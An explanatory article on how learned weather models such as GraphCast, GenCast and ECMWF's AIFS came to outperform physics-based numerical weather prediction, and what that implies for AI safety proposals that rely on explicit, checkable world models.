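# Learned weather models overtaking numerical weather prediction, and what this shows about explicit world models

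## What are the two ways of forecasting the weather, and why does their contest matter to AI safety?

Meteorologists forecast the weather by computer in two ways. In numerical weather prediction (NWP), a supercomputer solves equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, step by step, on a grid that covers the globe. The method became useful in the 1950s and 1960s, when, according to Eos, computers first ran fast enough to finish a forecast before the weather arrived. The newer way uses a learned weather model, a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one without solving the equations. Forecasting centres treated learned models mostly as an experiment until 2022, but these models have since overtaken the physics-based ones on most of the usual scores. The result has drawn interest outside meteorology because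 some proposals for making AI safe depend on models of the world that people can read and check.

The usual standard of comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs it alongside a learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which went into operation in February 2025. The centre upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

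### A physics-based forecast, step by step

A forecast starts with measurements. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to the IFS, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The satellite instruments measure radiation, not temperature or humidity directly. Each gas absorbs and emits radiation at its own wavelengths, so ECMWF can infer the air's temperature and humidity from these measurements.

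These observations contain errors and leave large gaps, but a simulation needs a value for every variable at every point of its grid. Forecasters fill the gaps through data assimilation. They take a short forecast, made from the previous estimate of the atmosphere, and adjust it slightly until it agrees closely with the new observations, allowing for the uncertainty in both. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation describes 4D-Var, the technique the centre has used since 1997. It repeatedly changes the starting conditions of the short forecast, within physical laws, until the forecast fits the observations in space and time. The main forecast then starts from the resulting estimate, called the *analysis*. When a centre runs the same assimilation system over decades of old observations, it produces a *reanalysis*, a consistent record of past weather. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, is the main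 training set for learned models.

Next the IFS moves the analysis forward in time. It holds winds, temperature, humidity and pressure at grid points about 9 km apart, on 137 levels from the ground upwards. The volume of its documentation on dynamics, ECMWF's *Part III* (2026), gives the equations, which express conservation laws. Two of them apply Newton's second law to the wind: air accelerates under differences in pressure, with a correction for the rotation of the Earth. A third keeps account of heat, a fourth of water vapour and a fifth of the total mass of air. The equation for water vapour shows the pattern:

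∂q/∂t + (transport of q by the wind) = P_q + K_q

Here q is specific humidity, the fraction of the air's mass that is water vapour. K_q represents horizontal diffusion, and P_q represents the vapour added or removed by processes too small for the grid, such as condensation inside a cloud. The equations for wind and temperature have their own P terms. The right-hand side of the mass equation is zero because the mass of air in a layer changes only if air flows in or out.

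At each step, the program traces the wind backwards from each grid point to find where the air arriving there started. It interpolates the values at that spot from neighbouring grid points, carries them forward, and then adds the increments from the small-scale processes. A step covers nine minutes, so a ten-day forecast needs 1,600 steps. Interpolation does not conserve mass exactly, so even this part of the code, which comes closest to pure physics, departs from the law it implements. ECMWF therefore adds a "mass fixer". For moisture and cloud, it compares the global total before and after transport and removes the difference, making larger corrections where the interpolation is probably worse.

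The P terms use approximations in place of known laws. A storm's updraught or the turbulence behind a hill can be far smaller than a 9 km grid box, but the combined effect of many such things shapes the large-scale flow. A *parameterisation* is a rule that estimates this combined effect from the values the grid holds. ECMWF's *Part IV* (2026) documents the IFS's parameterisations for radiation, turbulence, convection, clouds, several kinds of drag and the exchange of heat and water with the surface. For deep convection, the process behind thunderstorms, for example, the program calculates how much energy is available to rising air, assumes that convection will use up this energy over a given length of time, and sets the strength of the updraught to match. The assumption is reasonable but not a law of nature, and meteorologists have revised the scheme repeatedly since it was first published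 in 1989.

*Model structure*, a page of ECMWF's guide for forecasters, estimates that these parameterisations take about 47% of the computing time in a medium-range forecast. They also produce much of what the public wants to know, including rainfall, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground.

The rules contain numbers that modellers must choose, and some of these correspond to nothing directly observable, according to *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF*. Modellers therefore tune them by running the model, comparing its output with past observations and changing the numbers to reduce the mismatch. They have traditionally done this by hand, but *Efficient Parameter Calibration of Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (2026) uses an optimisation algorithm. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) also seeks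 to replace manual tuning. It generated artificial observations from a simplified atmospheric model with known parameters, then tested which methods could recover those parameters. A probabilistic method identified the most important ones more consistently than the alternatives. NWP therefore combines known laws with fitted approximations, and the fitting resembles, on a small scale, what the developers of a neural network do to every number in it.

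A single run of the model gives a *deterministic* forecast, one predicted future. It can mislead because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that a slight change in the starting conditions can lead to a large change in the weather some days later. The analysis of those conditions always contains some error. To find out how much that error could matter on a given day, forecasters run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start with slight differences. ECMWF has issued ensemble forecasts since 1992. Its *Fact sheet* on ensembles describes 51 runs: a control run from the best available data, and 50 others with small changes to both the starting conditions and the model. ECMWF has included changes to the model since 1998, because the model's approximations are uncertain too (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*).

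The spread of the 51 runs makes the forecast *probabilistic*. If the forecast is reliable, temperatures rise above a given threshold on 70% of the occasions when it gives a 70% chance that they will. For years ECMWF also issued a separate high-resolution single forecast, HRES, and many developers of learned models measured their early results against it. By 2026 HRES duplicated the control run, and the May upgrade removed the duplication.

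### What a learned model does instead

A learned weather model usually replaces only the part of forecasting that steps the atmosphere forward in time. Developers still give it an analysis, and it computes the state of the atmosphere some hours later using a very large number of adjustable values, the network's weights. Developers fit these weights to past weather, so they don't have to write down how air moves. They take the state that the reanalysis records for one moment, have the network predict the state six hours later, compare the prediction with the record, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this across decades of weather. For a ten-day forecast, they run the network 40 times, feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

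According to *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, ECMWF's 2025 history of the subject at the centre, the early networks used about 13 levels of the atmosphere, against 137 in the IFS. They represented only humidity, wind, temperature and geopotential (roughly, the height at which the air has a given pressure), with no explicit representation of clouds. They advanced the forecast six hours at a time, a step that would make a conventional physics-based model of similar resolution numerically unstable. A trained network could finish a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on one graphics processor, where the IFS needed about half an hour on some 50 supercomputer nodes. Running the forecast took roughly a thousandth of the energy, excluding training and data assimilation.

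Two ECMWF scientists, Dueben and Bauer, published the first attempt at this kind of medium-range forecasting in 2018, but the centre and others like it regarded such networks as a "scientific playground". The competition came mostly from outside meteorology. Between February and December 2022, Ryan Keisler, who had no institutional affiliation, and teams at NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind each published a learned global model. Huawei and Google DeepMind reported that their models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, beat the IFS on most variables. ECMWF now expects learned models to become the default tool for most forecasting, but thinks physics-based ones are unlikely to disappear in the foreseeable future.

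Chaos limits the learned models as well. Like the IFS, they start from an analysis that contains errors, and those errors grow whichever method produces the forecast. Even a perfect simulation or a perfect network would drift away from the real weather if it began from a slightly wrong state. A better model can remove only the part of the error that comes from the model's own faults, though that part evidently left some room for improvement. To deal with the remaining error, developers of learned models have also had to use ensembles, and ECMWF brought its first learned ensemble into operation in July 2025.

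### World models that people can read, and world models that they cannot

AI researchers use *world model* to mean any model that predicts what will happen next, or what would happen if someone took a given action. The IFS and a learned weather model both qualify under the first half of that definition.

The IFS is an *explicit* world model, meaning that people have written down its variables and rules in a form that others can read, check and reason about. Anyone can open the documentation, find the equation for water vapour, see which term represents clouds and object to it. This also helped when ECMWF's engineers added the mass fixer, because they knew which law the program was breaking, could measure by how much, and could put the repair in the right place. Anyone can look up the value of a tuned parameter too, but the only justification for that value may be that it improved the forecasts.

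The inputs and outputs of a learned weather model are as readable as those of a numerical model, since they are ordinary winds and temperatures. But the rule connecting them is spread across the weights, so no line of the program contains a claim about clouds that a meteorologist could dispute.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that AI researchers often cite, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that learning tends to beat built-in knowledge. He wrote that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the ...". His reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it will overtake one that relies on expert knowledge. In his view, search and learning are the two methods that scale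 this way without apparent limit.

Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In each case, Sutton sees researchers building their knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later, progress flattens, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back, until other researchers make a breakthrough by scaling up search and learning. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict in principle,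 but time spent on one is taken from the other. He advises researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries, and to leave out what people have already discovered.

Weather is not among Sutton's examples, and it fits his argument only in part. It fits because the equations in the IFS are about as pure an example of human knowledge as engineering offers, and general-purpose learning overtook them within a few years. It fits less well because the Go researchers he describes used their knowledge of the game to avoid heavy computation, whereas NWP has always turned more computation into better forecasts. According to ECMWF's overview of its modelling, its forecasts have a grid spacing of about 9 km, compared with more than 100 km in the first operational weather forecasts.

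### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Three components produce the guarantee. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, where a full proof is out of reach, bounds the probability that it fails to. If the specification forbids any action that leads to a person being injured, the verifier needs the world model to check whether the system's outputs would lead to an injury. Without it, the verifier could check only which outputs the system gives for which inputs. People should ideally be able to understand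 the world model, even if the AI system is a black box, because they have to be able to trust that the model is correct.

Such a scheme is attractive because testing alone can miss so much. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users got round its safety precautions within a day. But if the world model is wrong in some way that matters, a proof "relative to the world model" may not hold in the real world, where the AI system will act. So the approach needs a world model that is accurate enough to rely on and, preferably, legible enough to audit.

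Meteorologists have come closer to building such a thing than most. ECMWF has issued forecasts from an explicit model of the global atmosphere since 1979, and the weather has tested them every day. That this model should lose to networks nobody can read looks like bad news for guaranteed safe AI. A sceptic could put the argument like this:

1. The IFS is about as good as explicit world models get. Physicists know the governing laws, the data are plentiful, and the work has gone on for decades.
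2. Learned models nevertheless forecast better than the IFS on most measures, and each forecast costs far less.
3. An AI system that acts in society would need a world model that covers people and economies. Nobody has equations of motion for those, so explicit models of them will do worse still.
4. A safety plan that needs an explicit world model will therefore have to settle for a poor one, or give up on being able to read it.

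Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the third step. They doubt that engineers could always write sufficiently accurate models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand, and they suggest that machines learn or write the models instead. The other steps are weaker than they look. The winning networks train on reanalyses and start from analyses, both of which contain physics-based forecasts, so explicit modelling may not have lost as completely as the second step implies. High scores on ordinary weather may or may not carry over to unprecedented weather, where a safety guarantee would matter most. A verifier may also need a world model to have properties that forecast scores don't measure. And if learning is as powerful as Sutton believes, researchers might use it to produce explicit models good enough to compete. How far does the success of learned weather models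 count against safety plans that need an explicit, inspectable model of the world?

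## How do GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and their successors work?

Developers of a learned weather model leave out the equations of motion, but they still must decide what data the network receives, how information moves through it and how to measure its errors. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is the best example of these decisions, because it documents each stage in detail and Google DeepMind's later models keep much of the design.

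### One six-hour step of GraphCast

GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours earlier. The earlier state helps because the present one describes the atmosphere incompletely, and the difference between the two helps show how the weather is changing. In early experiments, two states gave better forecasts than one, but a third added too little to justify the extra memory.

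Each state is a set of numbers on a latitude-longitude grid of 1,038,240 points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Every point has five surface variables: temperature at two metres, two components of the wind at ten metres, sea-level pressure and precipitation. It also has six variables (temperature, humidity, geopotential and three components of the wind) at each of 37 pressure levels, from near the ground to the upper stratosphere. The total is 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers per point, or about 236 million for the globe.

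The network also receives inputs that don't need to be forecast, including the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and year, the height of the ground, and whether each grid point is on land or sea. Together with the two weather states, these make 474 numbers per grid point.

The first stage, the encoder, moves this information from the grid to a mesh that covers the sphere almost evenly, because grid points crowd together at the poles, where lines of longitude converge. GraphCast does its main computation on this mesh. To build it, the developers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four and pushed the new corners out to the surface of the sphere, six times in all. The finished mesh has 40,962 nodes, with neighbours a little over 100 km apart. For each node, a small neural network condenses data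 from nearby grid points into a list of 512 numbers. Training, not the developers, determines what these numbers represent.

The developers also kept the connections from every coarser version of the mesh, so some nodes are linked to others about 7,000 km away as well as to their neighbours. They call the result a *multi-mesh*.

The second stage, the processor, passes information along these links. For a link from a sending node s to a receiving node r, one round of this *message passing* computes

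e′ = f(e, v_s, v_r)

v_r′ = g(v_r, sum of all e′ arriving at r)

Here v_s and v_r are the lists of numbers at the two nodes, e is the link's own list, and f and g are small neural networks. The program adds the results to the old values and repeats the process for 16 rounds in total, each with its own f and g. With only the short links, information could travel less than 2,000 km in 16 rounds, but the long links let it cross the planet.

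Within a round, the same f and g apply everywhere on Earth, much as a physical law would. This sharing also keeps the model small. GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, far fewer than the number of values it uses to describe a single state of the atmosphere.

In the last stage, the decoder, each grid point receives information from the three corners of the mesh triangle that contains it. The output is a predicted change in each of the 227 variables, which the program adds to the present state:

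next state = present state + predicted change

The program uses each new state as the input for the next step, so any error in an early step carries into the later ones. The 40 steps of a ten-day forecast take less than a minute on one of Google's TPU chips.

### What GraphCast's training rewards

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Training tries to reduce a single number, the *loss*:

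loss = average over dates, steps and grid points of Σ_j s_j · w_j · a_i · (predicted − actual)²

The sum runs over every combination j of variable and pressure level. The factor a_i is the area that grid point i represents, which keeps the crowded points near the poles from counting too much. The factor s_j puts the variables on a common scale by dividing each squared error by the variance of that variable's six-hour changes. Geopotential runs to tens of thousands in its usual units and humidity to thousandths, so without s_j, humidity errors would add almost nothing to the sum.

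The remaining factor, w_j, reflects the developers' judgement about which errors matter. For variables above the surface, they made it proportional to pressure, a proxy for air density, so errors near the ground count most. At the surface, two-metre temperature has a weight of 1, and the other four variables have 0.1 each. The levels from 50 hPa (roughly 20 km above the ground) upward account for only 0.66% of the total weight. ECMWF's HRES kept its advantage over GraphCast mainly at those levels.

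GraphCast's developers first trained the network on single six-hour steps for 300,000 updates. In this phase it always started from a clean reanalysis, but after the first step of a real forecast it has to work from its own slightly wrong output. So they added 11,000 updates in which GraphCast ran for 2 steps, then 3, and eventually 12 (three days), with the loss covering every step. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs.

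### Pangu-Weather's two different choices

Huawei's Pangu-Weather appeared a month before GraphCast, and *Nature* published it in 2023. It uses the same quarter-degree grid and 39 years of ERA5 as GraphCast, but fewer variables, with five at each of 13 pressure levels, four at the surface and no precipitation. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) identified two reasons why earlier networks had performed worse than physics-based models, and designed their own network to address them.

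One weakness of earlier networks was that they treated the atmosphere as a flat image, with the different heights stacked like the colours of a photograph. Radiation and convection act across heights, so Bi and colleagues made height a separate dimension. Their network divides the atmosphere into small three-dimensional blocks and processes them with a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer updates each block with a weighted mixture of information from other blocks, calculating the weights from the blocks' contents and positions.

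Pangu-Weather adapts the Swin Transformer, a design for photographs whose position terms depend only on the offset between two blocks of the image. This suits photographs because an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. But on a latitude-longitude grid, one step east covers 28 km at the equator and almost nothing beside the pole, and air near the ground behaves differently from air in the stratosphere. According to *KunPeng* (2025), a paper on a related ocean model, Pangu-Weather replaces the relative position terms with Earth-specific ones. Training can set these separately for different latitudes and heights.

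The other weakness was that errors built up over many steps. FourCastNet, an earlier network from NVIDIA, needed 28 six-hour steps for a seven-day forecast. Bi and colleagues trained four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them to reach any given time in as few steps as possible. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) gives the example of a 31-hour forecast, which takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and one of 1. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps. But nothing forces the four networks to agree, so the 24-hour network may predict different weather for tomorrow than four steps of the 6-hour network.

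The four networks have about 256 million weights in total, and each took around 15 days to train on 192 graphics processors. Accuracy was still improving when the team's computing budget ran out.

ECMWF later combined elements of both designs in its deterministic AIFS, which uses a graph network as encoder and decoder, like GraphCast, with a transformer between them (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, *AIFS*, 2024). AIFS works in six-hour steps on 13 levels and also predicts cloud cover at three heights, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of models over the South Asian monsoon. ECMWF trained it first on ERA5 and then on its own operational analyses, because daily forecasts start from those.

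### The knowledge that stayed in and the knowledge that went

The developers of these models only partly followed Sutton's advice to leave out what people have already discovered. They built in the shape of the Earth through GraphCast's mesh and Pangu-Weather's position terms. They chose variables that meteorologists already use to describe the atmosphere, and added sunlight, terrain and coastlines as inputs. They also set the loss weights according to which forecast errors they thought mattered most.

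They left out the equations of motion, the conservation laws and the parameterisations. They specified which places can influence one another and left the form of that influence to training. (NeuralGCM, a hybrid, keeps the equations for the large-scale flow and learns the rest.)

Some of the structure is there to save memory and has little to do with meteorology. A standard transformer that compared every grid point with every other would have to handle about a trillion pairs. The multi-mesh needs only about 330,000 links, which is partly why Lam and colleagues chose it. If Sutton is right, such structure might disappear as computers improve. Structure that reflects the Earth's spherical shape will presumably stay useful for longer.

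### Why squared error blurs a forecast

The choice of loss had a side effect that shaped the next generation of models. Suppose that a storm with winds of 40 m/s will strike either town A or town B in five days' time. The chances are equal, the other town will be calm, and nothing in today's analysis shows which it will be. If a network predicts a wind of x at town A, its expected squared error there is

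½(x − 40)² + ½x²

This is smallest at x = 20, and the same calculation applies to town B. So the best forecast by this measure is a 20 m/s gale in both towns, although one will have hurricane-force wind and the other will be calm.

A network that picks one town does worse. If it puts the storm at A and the storm hits B, its squared error is 1,600 at A, for the storm that never came, and 1,600 at B, for the storm it missed. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. The forecast is right half the time, so its total error averages 1,600, compared with 800 for the blurred forecast, which always has a squared error of 400 in each town.

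For any uncertain quantity X, the expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of X plus (x − mean of X)², and a forecaster can reduce only the second part. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to predict the average of the possible futures given its input, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*. The possible futures one day ahead are similar, so their average looks like real weather. By ten days they differ so much that averaging them smooths the map and weakens its storms.

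Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on longer forecasts, by adding steps to the loss, made its forecasts more accurate at longer range but also blurrier. HRES follows one solution of its equations, so it doesn't blur in this way and incurs the double penalty in full.

Averaging also distorts quantities that users calculate from the forecast. Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the east or from the west. The average of the two winds is zero, even though the speed will certainly be 10 m/s. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that GraphCast substantially underestimates wind speeds for this reason.

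Running GraphCast from many slightly different starting states did not solve the problem when Price and colleagues tried it. Each forecast was still blurred, and the ensemble was consistently overconfident, meaning that its members differed from each other by less than their errors warranted.

### GenCast: a forecast refined out of noise

Google DeepMind's answer was GenCast, a *diffusion model*, the type of model many image generators use. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real examples and having the network recover the originals. GenCast's examples are changes in the weather over 12 hours, and the network also receives the two preceding states of the atmosphere. To make a forecast, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time bringing the result closer to a realistic 12-hour change. It adds the finished change to the present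 state and begins the next 12 hours with fresh noise. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast.

The result is sharp even though the network still trains on a kind of squared error. In the storm example, the first pass produces something close to the average, with a faint storm in each town, but the noise happens to tilt the candidate slightly towards one of them. The next pass averages only over futures that fit the tilted candidate, which strengthens the tilt, and by the last pass one storm is left. Different noise could have put it in the other town. Over many runs, about half the storms strike A and half strike B, as they should.

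Price and colleagues compared forecasts started one day and 15 days before Typhoon Hagibis hit Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual runs were sharp in both cases, but the average of 50 runs was blurry, like GraphCast's single forecast. This is good evidence that GraphCast's smoothness came from its training target, and that a neural network can produce detailed weather when it is trained to.

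GenCast keeps GraphCast's encoder, decoder and icosahedral mesh but replaces its message passing with a transformer. It predicts six surface variables and six others at each of 13 levels. It was trained only on single steps, using data from 1979 to 2018. Its drawback is that every step needs many passes through the network, so one 15-day run takes about eight minutes.

### Training on the score itself

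The models that followed take a shorter route. Their developers train them directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists already used to judge ensembles. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least as large as the actual outcome, y, and 0 otherwise, so it is the forecast someone with perfect foresight would have given. The score adds up the squared difference between F(z) and this perfect forecast over all values of z, and a lower score is better.

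In the storm example, take a forecast that gives town A a 50% chance of 40 m/s and a 50% chance of calm. Between 0 and 40, F(z) is 0.5. If the storm strikes A, the perfect forecast is 0 over that range, so the squared gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.25 × 40 = 10. If it misses, the perfect forecast is 1, and the score is again 10. Other forecasts for town A do worse on average:

| Forecast for town A | CRPS if the storm hits | CRPS if it misses | Average |
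|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s for certain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 m/s for certain | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% chance of 40 m/s, 10% calm | 0.4 | 32.4 | 16.4 |
| 50% chance of 40 m/s, 50% calm | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The blurred forecast no longer has an advantage. Whatever the distribution, only the forecast with the true probabilities gets the best average score. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

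A network produces individual forecasts, and the distribution F exists only through them. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, therefore estimate the score from samples. Their model is the basis of Google's WeatherNext 2. During training it makes just two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from the same starting point with different random numbers, and the loss for each variable at each place is

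½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first two terms pull both forecasts towards the outcome, and the third lowers the loss as the forecasts move apart. Together, the terms simplify to zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise to the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. A network that scatters its forecasts too widely will often have a large loss, because both come from the same distribution and can land far from the outcome on the same side.

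ECMWF uses nearly the same loss for the AIFS ensemble. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that if one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the original loss doesn't penalize the other, whatever its value. Exact matches are rare in ordinary arithmetic but more likely at the reduced precision usually used to train neural networks. The team therefore mixed in 5% of an older version of the CRPS that always penalizes a wrong forecast, and called the result the "almost fair" CRPS.

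### Where the randomness enters

The network needs random input to produce two different forecasts from the same starting point. WeatherNext 2 draws 32 random numbers at each step and uses them to adjust every layer of the network, with each layer's adjustment the same everywhere on the globe. The AIFS ensemble instead draws separate random numbers for each point of its internal grid.

This choice matters because the loss scores every place separately. Suppose exactly one storm is coming, and it is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A network that tossed a separate coin for each town would get a perfect score in both, yet a quarter of its forecasts would contain two storms and another quarter none. Alet and colleagues think WeatherNext 2 mostly avoids this because 32 random numbers have to account for all the variation among some 87 million output values. With so little randomness available,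 the easiest way to get every place right may be to get the connections between places right too. They offer this as intuition and say it guarantees nothing. A stripped-down version trained only on single steps, with no reward for consistency between places, still captured much of the spatial structure, which supports their explanation.

WeatherNext 2 also accounts for uncertainty about the network's weights. Forty-odd years of weather data don't fully determine them, so Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting values and took an equal share of forecasts from each. Each network has about 180 million weights and took about three days to train. The team trained a replacement for one of the original four because some of its forecasts became unstable. Since each step needs only one pass through the network, a 15-day forecast takes under a minute, an eighth of GenCast's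 time.

The AIFS ensemble is a single network of 229 million weights. ECMWF trained the quarter-degree version for about a week on 128 GPUs, in stages like GraphCast's, and used operational analyses for the last stage. The ensemble's members start from the varied initial states that ECMWF prepares for the IFS ensemble, so their spread comes from both those differences and the network's random numbers.

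Lang and colleagues also fixed a problem with adding a predicted change to the present state. To move a band of rain, the network has to remove it exactly from its old position and add it at the new one. Any mismatch leaves a trace of the old band, which carries into the next step. The AIFS ensemble smooths the old state to a resolution of about 300 km before adding the change, so little fine detail remains to be removed.

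Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns in WeatherNext 2's forecasts of high-altitude humidity that match the mesh inside the network, and its successor, WeatherNext 3, has them too. Google released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026 and uses it in Search, Gemini and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The new model has a larger network but keeps WeatherNext 2's training method. It also takes in hourly satellite images, which allow a new forecast every hour, and learns to predict the readings of individual weather stations.

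In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) attribute the patterns to the loss, which lets the network improve its score at each point while making the relations between points less realistic. The station forecasts have a related fault. A run's temperatures can jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers, because one draw makes the whole globe slightly too warm and the next slightly too cold. These faults largely cancel out in the median and the probabilities calculated from all 64 runs. They hardly affect a forecast of the chance of frost in one town tonight, but they can mislead anyone who follows a single run hour by hour to see how the weather might develop.

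## By how much did learned models win, and at what?

Until early 2022, ECMWF's scientists thought a learned model was unlikely ever to produce the daily forecast, and so a poor use of the centre's resources. Early results supported this view, as Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2023) recall in *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting*. The centre's 2018 attempt had a resolution of about 500 km and predicted only the geopotential at 500 hPa, which shows the large highs and lows some 5.5 km up. WeatherBench, a public benchmark, then gave researchers from any field a shared data set and scoring system. For the next few years, their networks forecast about as well as the IFS would have done on a very coarse grid, with points around 200 km apart. ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning in 2021. In 2023 it celebrated a milestone, a neural network that monitors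 incoming observations. By then, networks from technology companies were rivalling the IFS itself.

### The early wins, 2022 to 2024

Google DeepMind tested GraphCast against HRES on 1,380 targets. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, such as the temperature at 850 hPa three days ahead. Lam and colleagues report that GraphCast was more accurate on over 90% of all targets, and on 99.7% of those in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where nearly all weather happens. They also report that in a live forecast in September 2023, GraphCast predicted about nine days ahead that Hurricane Lee would reach Nova Scotia, while conventional forecasts settled on Nova Scotia about six days ahead. The developers chose that storm themselves, so it adds little to the evidence from the 1,380 targets.

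ECMWF's own evaluation of Pangu-Weather is more credible because any interest the centre had was in its own model, the IFS. Its scientists started the network from the same analysis as the IFS and scored it against observations as well as analyses. Over Europe in the winter of 2022–23, the two systems were about equally accurate at forecasting 500 hPa geopotential six days ahead. Both did badly near the end of January, which suggests that the cause was their shared analysis or unusually unpredictable weather. For the tropical cyclones of 2018, Pangu-Weather located storm centres about as well as HRES over the first five days, but its storms were too weak. Its two-day forecast of Cyclone Freddy in 2023 put the storm in the right place, but with winds well below the real ones. Chantry and colleagues called the network a "legitimate rival" to the IFS.

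GenCast then beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field. The targets are 44 quantities (four at the surface and five at each of eight heights), each forecast at 30 lead times 12 hours apart.

These percentages measure how often a model wins, so a win by 0.1% counts as much as a win by 20%. The targets also overlap a good deal, because a network that gets the temperature right at one height will usually get it nearly right at the next. A model could therefore win on 97% of targets and still be only slightly better.

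### The margin in 2026

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a close relative of WeatherNext 2 that also learns from records of past storms. On general weather throughout 2023, its CRPS was better than the IFS ensemble's on 99.2% of targets, by 10.8% on average and by 27.6% at most. GenCast had been weak against the IFS ensemble in the first days of a forecast, but WeatherNext Cyclones is strong at all lead times.

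The team also found that the learned model's error took an average of 26.2 hours longer to grow as large as the IFS ensemble's. So a learned forecast for Friday is about as good as an IFS ensemble forecast for Thursday. Better observations, physics and computers have extended useful NWP forecasts by roughly one day per decade, so the learned models are about ten years ahead of that trend.

That is Google DeepMind's evaluation of its own model on average weather. Independent comparisons of ECMWF's AIFS have often looked at extreme heat, cold, wind and rain, where its lead is less consistent. Olivetti and Messori found in 2025 that AIFS beat HRES on extreme temperatures and winds at many locations, but HRES had smaller errors at many points on land, especially at longer lead times. Pan and colleagues found that AIFS made smaller errors in rainfall over China up to five days ahead, but which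 model was better at extreme rain depended on the score used.

Which forecast is more useful can also depend on who is using it. Olivetti and colleagues (2026) worked out how much money each would save people deciding whether to protect themselves. HRES correctly predicted more of the extreme events, so it was worth more to people who can act cheaply, such as a gardener covering plants against frost. AIFS gave fewer false alarms, which made it worth more where acting is expensive, such as at a port that would have to close.

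Across the studies, learned models mostly forecast extreme temperatures, tropical cyclone tracks and the position of large weather systems better than physics-based models do. The evidence on extreme rain is mixed. Physics-based models seem to predict the strength of an event better, and they still do better on record-breaking weather. Most of these studies tested single forecasts from networks like GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and the newer learned ensembles may well do better.

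Learned models also make longer forecasts, which depend less on the starting conditions and more on slow influences like the ocean. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental version of the AIFS ensemble that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It matches the skill of the IFS ensemble from the second week to the sixth, with much smaller systematic errors. It also predicts the storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a disturbance that travels eastwards around the tropics, about eight days further ahead than the IFS.

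The US weather agency NOAA has its own learned ensemble, AI-GEFS. Forecasters at NOAA's National Hurricane Center can view AI-GEFS beside Google DeepMind's model on an experimental system, according to the National Weather Service.

### Hurricanes, with someone else keeping score

The National Hurricane Center began using learned models in live forecasting in 2025, and its records are the best public evidence on how well they work. The forecasts come before the storms do, and the developers don't mark their own work. The centre compares each forecast with the "best track", a record of the storm's position and strength that its specialists settle on afterwards, so no weather model's analysis serves as the truth. (The centre isn't wholly detached. Two of the four people who wrote its report on the 2025 season are also co-authors of the *Nature* paper.)

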